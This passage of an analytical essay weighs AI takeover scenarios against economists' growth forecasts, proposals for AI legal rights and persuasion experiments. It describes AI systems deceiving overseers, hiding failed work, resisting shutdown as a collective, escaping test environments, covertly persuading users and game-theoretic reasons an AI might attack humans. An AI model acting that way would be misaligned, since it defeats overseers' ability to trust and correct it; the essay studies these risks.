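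The economic effects stay small partly because OpenBrain doesn't release its best models right away. In May 2027 the President's advisers wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, but OpenBrain has no plans to sell Agent-2 or Agent-3 soon, which delays the job losses. It releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, in July, three months before the committee votes on Agent-4.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by October, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. If, for illustration, a third of American jobs in 2024 were remote, AI would be doing about 8 per cent of all the jobs that existed that year. Roughly seven out of eight of the people affected must then have found other work, left the labour force or kept a job with different duties. The calculation is rough, since AI may have taken over some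 of these jobs before the year in question, but it shows how much adjustment the scenario assumes. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain this adjustment only by noting that AI has created some new jobs.

In the race ending, very high salaries draw displaced workers into special economic zones in 2028. They build factories while an AI directs every detail through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By late 2029, most people either live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of a job. AI systems in government manage the transition so well that people are "happy to be replaced". The slowdown ending describes the transition in almost the same words, although its AI, unlike the AI in the race ending, is loyal to the people who control it.

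Job losses affect politics in *AI 2027*. In August 2027, the White House responds to the public's worries with job training and unemployment insurance, then goes back to racing China. Job losses later add to the public anger behind the committee's vote to slow down, and in 2028 every presidential candidate supports a safety net. But no company loses sales because its customers are out of work, and the job losses never slow investment in AI.

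The labour market could still affect the scenario's outcome. If unemployment had risen by five points before October 2027, the extra anger might have changed two votes in the race ending. Such a rise would have been possible only if OpenBrain had sold its strongest models earlier or the scenario had unfolded more slowly.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the reverse. A company that automates its own research first can build its most dangerous systems before most voters have noticed any change at work.

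### Jobs and growth in *AI 2040*

The labour market changes far more in *AI 2040*. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Economic growth reaches about 85 per cent by 2032–33, and countries agree to cap it at one doubling a year by limiting computing power through tradable permits. The proceeds fund a citizens' dividend that replaces lost wages.

The plan is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project presents effects like these as predictions of what would follow if governments adopted it.

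In the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70 per cent a year, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Growing at the cap of one doubling a year would multiply output by 1,024 over ten years, so the economy must grow more slowly than the cap allows for much of the decade.

Kokotajlo also thinks the upheaval would destroy today's political factions and create new ones, and that many ideologies would wither. But he expects social change to lag behind technology, because people would still think at their usual speed however fast their AI assistants worked.

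*AI 2040* doesn't hold the economy fixed, but its benign outcome depends on its assumption that the American government is wise. In the scenario, 92 per cent of people have no job, and most of them need the dividend. If a later government cut it, they could not strike. GO-Science's scenarios for 2030 explicitly vary the labour market, including in a takeoff scenario with misaligned AI.

### What economists expect

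In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, forecasters with excellent track records, and the general public. The economists included people who publish on AI, speakers at major conferences on AI and the economy, and faculty at the top 100 economics departments.

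Respondents first forecast the American economy while allowing for everything they expected to happen, including progress in AI. They then gave separate forecasts for three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
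- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run. In the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth of around 4 per cent, and the economists alone 3.5 per cent. The experts also expected labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

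One forecast has a participation rate of 55 per cent in 2050, while another has 8 per cent of people in jobs by 2036–37. Both assume fairly similar AI, since robots in the rapid scenario can already work almost anywhere by 2030. Most of the gap comes from different expectations about what people would do with such systems.

The assumptions behind the economists' forecasts are explicit. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. The economists' reasons for expecting little change included slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and the time it takes to build infrastructure.

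### What the experts disagree about

People who expect different growth rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how a given level of capability would affect the economy. Each respondent gave Karger and colleagues a probability for every scenario and a forecast within it, so they could calculate how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the spread (variance) of the forecasts. In the long-run forecasts, most of the disagreement was about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

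An invented example shows how this can happen. Two economists both expect growth of 2.5 per cent without rapid AI progress and 3.5 per cent with it. One gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent, so their overall forecasts are 2.64 and 3.0 per cent, a difference of 0.36 points. If both instead give it a 14 per cent chance, but one expects rapid progress to bring growth of 3.5 per cent and the other 15 per cent, their overall forecasts are 2.64 and 4.25 per cent. The difference is then 1.61 points, although they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

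Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study. That now looks low, given how quickly AI has improved in 2026. But raising it would do little to change a typical economist's growth forecast. To change that forecast, someone would have to argue about how quickly companies reorganise, how governments respond and how soon robots become plentiful.

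The survey's median forecast of 2.5 per cent is not evidence against takeover, nor does it show that economists think AI is safe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of them mentioned extreme outcomes, including existential risk, social collapse and war. A median doesn't show such possibilities, since someone who gave catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and explosive growth another 10 per cent could still have a median close to 2.5 per cent.

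### Why more capable AI may not bring fast growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that the explosion in its abilities has already begun. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. People in the AI industry often expect much faster growth, and Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others.

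| Forecast | Annual growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues: median in all groups | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Karger and colleagues: economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Moll and Imas: baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Amodei: what AI could bring | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Aschenbrenner: what the coming decade could see | 30% or more | Under 3 years |
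| *AI 2040*, by 2032–33 | About 85% | About 14 months |

One reason for the lower forecasts is that the work AI can't do limits the value of the work it can do. Suppose AI takes over half the work in an economy at no cost, and the people who did it move to the other half. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, its output can at most double, because people still have to do the remaining half. If companies made the change in three years, output would grow by up to 26 per cent a year. Over ten years the rate would be about 7 per cent, and over thirty years 2.3 per cent. The same AI could therefore produce a boom or ordinary growth, depending on how fast companies adopted it.

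Robots could remove the limit by doing the other half of the work too, but they would have to be built first. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, making one for each of America's roughly 160 million workers would take more than 13 years, or less than four if production doubled every year. The very high growth in both scenarios depends on this doubling, which happens because robots build the factories that make more robots.

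Fast growth also doesn't guarantee higher wages. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three scenarios from an Anthropic economic model. In the most extreme one, the economy is about a third larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Since 45 per cent of 1.33 is 0.60, workers as a group earn what they would have earned without AI, and the whole gain goes to investors.

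White-collar employment falls by more than 20 per cent in that scenario and by about 4 per cent in the middle one. Axios points out that the three scenarios leave out political obstacles. They therefore let jobs respond to AI while holding politics fixed, even though a country that lost one in five office jobs within a few years would probably try to intervene.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, for example, organisations have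 good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising and controlling AI.

Slow adoption would reduce the risk of takeover. AI would run fewer important systems at any given time, and institutions would learn from small failures while most people still had their jobs. Slow adoption protects less if the dangerous steps happen inside a single company. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research speeds up because copies of its own model work in its own data centres, which doesn't require any hospital or bank to adopt AI.

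In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published the article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong general AI arrived, but that strong general AI would not behave like one if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

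After these concessions, much of the remaining dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team is about whether strong general AI will arrive soon. In their joint article, they largely agree that AI of that strength would break the normal pattern. By contrast, most economists in the survey expected a fairly normal economy even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. The survey's rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence, which explains some of the difference. The economists may also have doubted that such abilities would ever spread as widely as the scenario allowed.

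### Employment data so far

The labour market has changed most for young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. According to Karger and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers had seen little effect. Pay in the exposed jobs rose at the same time, which suggests that companies were employing fewer but more experienced people.

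AI's effects on the labour market as a whole have been small. In a 2025 study, Gimbel and colleagues found that the balance between occupations more and less exposed to AI had stayed broadly stable.

AI may be only part of the explanation. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found similar declines among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Higher interest rates or a drop in demand for certain services could produce the same pattern. Another study they cite found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

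*AI 2027*'s predictions about jobs had held up fairly well by early 2026. Its late-2026 chapter predicts trouble for junior programmers without mass unemployment, and the studies describe something close to that. But this is weak evidence for *AI 2027* over its critics, because they predict almost the same thing for 2026. *AI 2027* has unemployment up by only one percentage point in October 2027, the month of the committee's vote. Until then, someone watching only the unemployment rate could not tell whether the world was heading for a takeover or adopting AI as slowly as it adopted electricity.

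### How job losses could slow AI down

Job losses would slow AI development only if many people lost work, blamed AI and had enough political influence to make a government act. The government would then have to restrict AI, not just compensate displaced workers, and do so before AI systems that could take control exist.

Politicians in 2026 seem more drawn to compensation. Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under two presidents, complains in *On AI* that political leaders increasingly respond to the prospect of job losses by proposing an "AI dividend", which would give every American an equal stake in the gains (Sperling 2026). He argues that the goal should be full employment instead, and that Silicon Valley's earlier enthusiasm for a universal basic income treated permanent joblessness as something to accept.

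Economists and the public also differ about how to respond to job losses from AI. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72 per cent of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and 14 per cent a job guarantee. The public supported both targeted measures, such as retraining, and broader ones. None of these policies would slow AI development. A generous basic income might speed it up by preventing hardship that would turn voters against AI. This is roughly what happens in *AI 2027* once people are happy to be replaced.

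Job losses could also slow AI by reducing demand, without any new law. Euronews (2026) describes a scenario in which displaced office workers move into lower-paid jobs and manual trades, pushing down wages there too. In this scenario, the American economy enters a recession by mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10 per cent by 2028. Such a recession could cut AI companies' sales and slow their research, but employers needing to save money might also replace more of their staff with AI, which would have the opposite effect. *AI 2027* leaves out both possibilities.

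### How job losses could speed up the loss of control

*AI 2027* gives a small example of the opposite effect, in which automation makes dissent easier to ignore. In May 2027, when the Pentagon requires security clearances at OpenBrain, the company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might leak information. This does OpenBrain relatively little harm because AI already does so much of the work. A year or two earlier, losing those researchers would have hurt the company more, and their objections would have carried more weight. Automation doesn't silence everyone, though, and a whistleblower still leaks the memo in October.

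Governments may listen to citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes, so citizens could lose influence as AI takes over most of their work. Workers can resist a policy between elections by striking, but a strike would put little pressure on the government once that happens. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people begin to see by 2029 that almost all government revenue will come from taxing or nationalising AI companies. They can still vote, but they depend on government payments funded by AI.

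In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo proposes spreading power among many AI companies before jobs disappear. He told Rodriguez and Cox that AI would by then be a commodity, with competing companies selling equivalent products under transparency rules like those for food labels, so no company could use an army of AIs to manipulate elections. In effect, competition and transparency would replace some of the leverage people once had through their work. If those protections failed, people without jobs would have fewer ways to restore them than people have today.

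Timing largely determines which effect is stronger. If many office jobs disappeared several years before AI could automate its own development, the people affected would still have savings, colleagues and skills that the economy needed. They could press hard for restrictions, and a scenario that ignored them would overstate the risk of takeover. If AI companies automate their own work first, as Kokotajlo thinks they are doing, most job losses will come after the decisive choices about AI. Voters would have little reason to object before those choices were made, and by the time they had a reason, they would be losing the leverage that comes from being needed at work.

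## Legal personhood, property and contracts for AI systems

In law, an AI system is somebody's property, so unlike the workers it replaces, it cannot own a house, sign a lease or sue. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this arrangement pushes humans and AI systems towards violent conflict, and that giving AI systems some of the rights companies have would make conflict less likely. If they are right, a takeover scenario that leaves the legal status of AI unchanged holds fixed one of the causes of the takeover.

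### What a legal person is

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. A company is a legal person, although it has no mind or body and people have to sign and speak for it. It can own a factory, borrow money, sue a supplier and pay damages in its own name, and it keeps its property when its founders die.

Legal personhood is separate from moral status. A being has moral status if the way others treat it matters for that being's own sake. Many philosophers think a mouse has moral status because it can suffer, but it can't own anything or sue anyone. A company can do both, although it feels nothing. A legislature could therefore let AI systems own property without deciding whether they are conscious, or forbid cruelty to them without letting them own anything.

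### How an AI system acts in law today

When an AI agent orders groceries, it uses its user's account and card, and the contract is between the user and the shop. American law has allowed this for about 25 years. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. The contract binds the person or company using the software, not the software itself.

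Responsibility for an AI system's mistakes also falls on the company behind it. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about a bereavement fare, the airline told a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. When AI systems broke out of their test environments in 2026, the European Commission likewise sent its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Salib and Goldstein expect rules that govern AI only through people to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight.

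### Legal status in the scenarios

*AI 2027* states in a footnote that whether the AI systems are sentient doesn't matter to the story. That is reasonable, since the plot depends only on what they do. AI agents in the scenario learn to make small purchases without asking. This changes people's habits but not the law, because the user is still the buyer.

In the race ending, Agent-5 doesn't need legal rights of its own because OpenBrain already has them. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, and the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so it can buy the car factories it wants to convert with less than 1% of its shares. An AI that directs such a company can use the company's property, contracts and lawyers without owning anything itself, so a law against AI personhood would not have changed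 the race ending.

AI systems bargain over property in the slowdown ending. In July 2028 the American Safer-4 and the Chinese DeepCent-2 secretly agree that Safer-4 will get the rights to most of the resources in space. Neither trusts the other and no court could enforce the deal, so they design a new AI whose first priority is to enforce it, and chips that can run only that AI. Nobody in the story offers Agent-4 a bargain with humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues list the rights of "digital minds" among the questions that society must settle, but those questions come up only in 2029, after superintelligence has arrived.

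*AI 2040* lets AI systems refuse tasks they find aversive and receive payment for their work, and developers preserve retired systems instead of deleting them. The reasons are partly ethical and partly practical, since well-treated systems may be more willing to cooperate and report problems. Humans still decide which systems exist and when they may become more capable.

### Why Salib and Goldstein expect conflict

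Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that plan strategically, have goals somewhat different from ours, and are moderately powerful. Humans can't reliably control such systems, but the systems can't be sure of winning a fight either. The analysis treats humans as one player and AI systems as another, and each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. In this table of payoffs, the human one comes first:

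| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

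Ownership helps produce these payoffs. A company owns all of its AI's time and earnings. If the AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the company. Threatening the AI with punishment provides no further deterrent, because it already expects to lose everything.

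The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size, and that order depends on attack being easier than defence. Suppose defences like Buterin's cut the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent from 5,000 to 2,900. Each side would then do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone, and peace would be possible without giving AIs any rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

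### Why a right against deletion is not enough

If the law forbade companies to delete a misaligned AI but let them keep it working for human ends, the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example would get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans would get 3,500. This outcome is only barely stable, because humans have to leave the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it, so there must be more than 4,000 to share.

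The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Humans give something up with every concession, and if they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a motive to break the promise while they still can.

It is also unclear whether each copy of an AI would hold the right, or all its copies together. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but the collective of copies tries to preserve itself. A right that protected single copies would give Agent-4 almost nothing it cares about. Property raises the same problem, since a court would need to know whether a bank account belonged to one copy or to all of them. Salib and Goldstein leave this question open.

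### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, keep what it earned, and sue a customer who refused to pay. A single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small deals, though, and the two sides can repeat them.

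In the game, each side earns 3 from each deal. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking, so both do better if they keep trading.

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, however, since a side that expects an attack should still strike first. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading has the higher expected payoff only while the chance that the other side will attack is below 50 per cent. At 10,000 the limit is 83 per cent, and at 5,100 it is 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want legislatures to grant the rights early, while humans could still dominate AI systems. Giving up that advantage would be a sacrifice, which would make the offer believable.

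The calculation of 1,667 deals assumes that trade never breaks down. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for discounting would generally only require more deals, but if the risk of breakdown is high enough, no number of deals is sufficient. If each deal had a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, each side could expect to earn 3,000 in total, however long they hoped to continue, which is less than the 5,000 an attack could win. For trade to beat attack, that chance must stay below 0.06 per cent. Similarly, if trade had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have to earn each side more than 500 a year. Billions of contracts might earn that much, but a few research deals would not.

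Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. There are exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Moreover, neither side in these cases could expect the other to become many times more intelligent within a few years.

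### Lawful wealth and influence

The rights that let an AI trade would also let it grow rich. Suppose AI systems owned 0.1 per cent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 50 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 5 per cent. They would own half of the total after about 19 years without breaking any law. The game leaves out this possibility because its players can only trade or attack.

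Salib and Goldstein worry mainly that a moderately powerful AI would use its wealth to become unbeatable and then attack. They would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not spend money on weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to keep records of how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, as well as on the harm already done. Such duties work only if a regulator can detect violations by systems that may be cleverer than its staff.

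Their other reply is that, without rights, conflict with such an AI is practically certain, so rights can only prevent or delay it. Whether granting rights reduces the risk to humans depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that rights cut the chance of conflict to 40 per cent but made the AI so strong that humans would lose 90 per cent of conflicts instead of half. The risk of losing would then be 36 per cent. Without rights, the risk would be 50 per cent if conflict were certain, so granting them would help. But if the chance of conflict without rights were only 60 per cent, the risk would be 30 per cent, and granting them would make things worse.

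*AI 2027* only partly supports the assumption. Agent-4 works against humans, but in the slowdown ending OpenBrain shuts it down without resistance.

### Trade with a much stronger AI

An AI that does everything better than people might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a tax lawyer who could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She bills $1,000 an hour, so it makes sense to pay an accountant $300 and spend the half-hour earning $500. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

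This works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something people don't need. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. If energy were scarce, the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the scarce resource is land. By 2030 the robot economy has filled its special economic zones and much of the ocean. People have little left to sell it except scrap, but trade continues almost until the AI Consensus-1 kills them.

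The game also leaves out what the winner of a war could produce afterwards. If an AI could earn 2 per round after winning by doing the human work itself, trade would have to last more than 5,000 rounds, rather than 1,667, for peace to be better for the AI than attack. If it could earn 3 per round alone, peace would never be better.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain an AI strong enough to win a war with almost no losses. They suggest ensuring that war would still seriously harm the AI, for example with an imperfect off-switch or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were losing. An AI would then have reason to keep the peace even when it gained little from trade, provided it couldn't disable these systems first.

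### Withdrawing rights

Once AI systems own businesses and employ people, many voters will depend on them, making the systems' rights hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein call this difficulty the best argument against granting rights too early. They reply that people would unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening event, such as a failed AI takeover.

That reply depends on a visible event, which Agent-5 would never provide because it mostly follows the rules and does something nefarious only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. Making rights easy to withdraw doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI would then have less reason to rely on them. The proposal works best if humans keep the rights in place because they benefit from trade, but that condition is least certain to hold when AI is strongest.

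### Laws and company rules

American states have so far moved against legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho barred it in 2022, and Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors, and holding people responsible for the harm their systems cause.

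The Idaho and Utah laws rule out what Salib and Goldstein recommend, but they don't stop an AI from directing a company that has human officers. Ohio's ban on AI directors comes closer to blocking the route Agent-5 takes, but it would still allow a human director to approve whatever the AI suggests.

Companies can also protect AI systems without any change in the law. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban took effect on 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), it applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban is a company rule for users, so it gives the models no claim in court.

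Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. His argument is about what developers teach AI systems, whereas Salib and Goldstein's is about what the law lets them do, and a legislature could grant contract rights without anyone telling an AI that it has feelings. But the rights would affect an AI's behaviour only if it knew about them and cared about keeping what it earned, and an AI that cares about its own property may also be harder to shut down.

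### Which way each legal change pushes the risk

| Legal change | Likely effect on takeover risk | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI personhood | Small | Whether AI systems can act through companies instead |
| Ban on AI running companies | Lower | Whether regulators can tell who really makes the decisions |
| Strict liability for owners | Lower | Whether harm shows up before an AI can escape control |
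| Right against deletion, on its own | Uncertain, possibly higher | Whether humans can still contain a misaligned system |
| Rights to contract, own property and sue | Lower for moderately powerful AI, higher if it then becomes unbeatable | How long people remain useful to it, and whether the attached duties hold |
| Rights to self-improvement, copying and privacy | Higher | Whether humans can track how powerful AI systems have become |

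Salib and Goldstein themselves oppose the rights in the last row. If an AI could copy itself freely, its copies might soon outnumber people, and an AI with strong privacy rights could develop new abilities without anyone noticing.

Takeoff speed matters most for the rights to contract, own property and sue. In the race ending, an AI is moderately powerful for only a few months, which is too short for humans and AI systems to build the trading record that would make peace between them believable. The rights would have to exist before then, while AI systems were still weak and voters saw little reason to grant them.

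## Human judgement, skills and susceptibility to persuasion

In *AI 2027*, the ten committee members who vote on Agent-4 in October 2027 have had capable AI assistants for a couple of years, yet they weigh the evidence much as a committee would have in 2025. Fear of China and fear of Agent-4 sway them, but years of taking AI advice have not noticeably changed how they think. In the race ending, senior officials come to depend on Agent-5, but only after the vote.

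Holding human judgement fixed in this way leaves out three possible changes. AI could become much better at persuading people. People could lose skills because AI does the work for them. They could also judge better, either with help from AI or because medicine or genetics has improved their thinking. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that politicians, officials, journalists and voters all do cognitive work, the kind of work in which he expects AI to make the most difference. A scenario in which AI transforms research but legislators think as they did before therefore needs a reason for the difference.

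### Deciding whether to trust an AI system

In many takeover scenarios, the people overseeing an AI system must decide whether to believe what it says about itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that this is hard because a company can write down the principles it wants a model to follow and train the model on them, but can't check whether the training worked. In their scenario, Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear. In a few rigged demonstrations, it hides evidence that it failed at a task because that gets it better ratings.

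Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a system is deceiving her, and the system gives her a fluent explanation of why it is safe. A deceptive system would be as likely as an honest one to give that explanation, so her estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If it falls to 16 per cent, the system has persuaded her without giving her any evidence.

Suppose she now runs a test that clears 90 per cent of honest systems and 30 per cent of deceptive ones. If the system passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 30 per cent to 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 12.5 per cent. She feels about as reassured as she did after the explanation, but the test, unlike the explanation, justifies that feeling.

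### Persuasion in open conversation

The 14-point drop in this example is close to the average effect of AI in a large set of experiments on political opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

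The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
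|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also persuaded people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

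The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and how often a persuader made false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied.

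Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a follow-up on donations found no lasting effect. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with strangers, and the experiments did not compare AI with an exceptionally persuasive politician, such as Bill Clinton, talking to voters in person. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that today's AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch also thinks that researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

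### Persuasion by stealth

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot that tries to persuade people without telling them. They built their own chatbot service and had American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks. The first used an ordinary chatbot. The second used one with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

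Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change is within the margin of error, although a broader measure based on three questions detected a small effect.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw a mention. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

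Velez and colleagues list reasons why a determined company might do better. It could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions, and its users wouldn't know they were in a study. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

### Mass manipulation and the persuasion of overseers

These results count against scenarios in which AI quietly wins over a whole population within weeks. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, but it wouldn't make a hostile public welcome a takeover. Anyone proposing a scenario that depends on secret mass persuasion has to explain how the subject keeps coming up in conversations, and why neither users nor outside auditors notice persuasion that has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

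The field experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how hard it is to deliver a covert message, but it hardly tests what hundreds of hours with a trusted AI companion would do. Over eight weeks, the covert chatbot discussed basic income with the average user in two or three conversations and devoted about 54 words to it each time. That is less text in total than a single typical AI reply in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes argues that the main limit on persuasion is personal time with the listener, and that friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do. An AI companion could therefore have a large effect without superhuman skill.

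The most important persuasion in *AI 2027* is aimed at a few officials. They ask the AI about its own safety, so it doesn't need to wait for a chance to persuade them. These conversations resemble the open condition, in which participants changed their minds even though they recognised the attempt to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI could sway the people auditing it.

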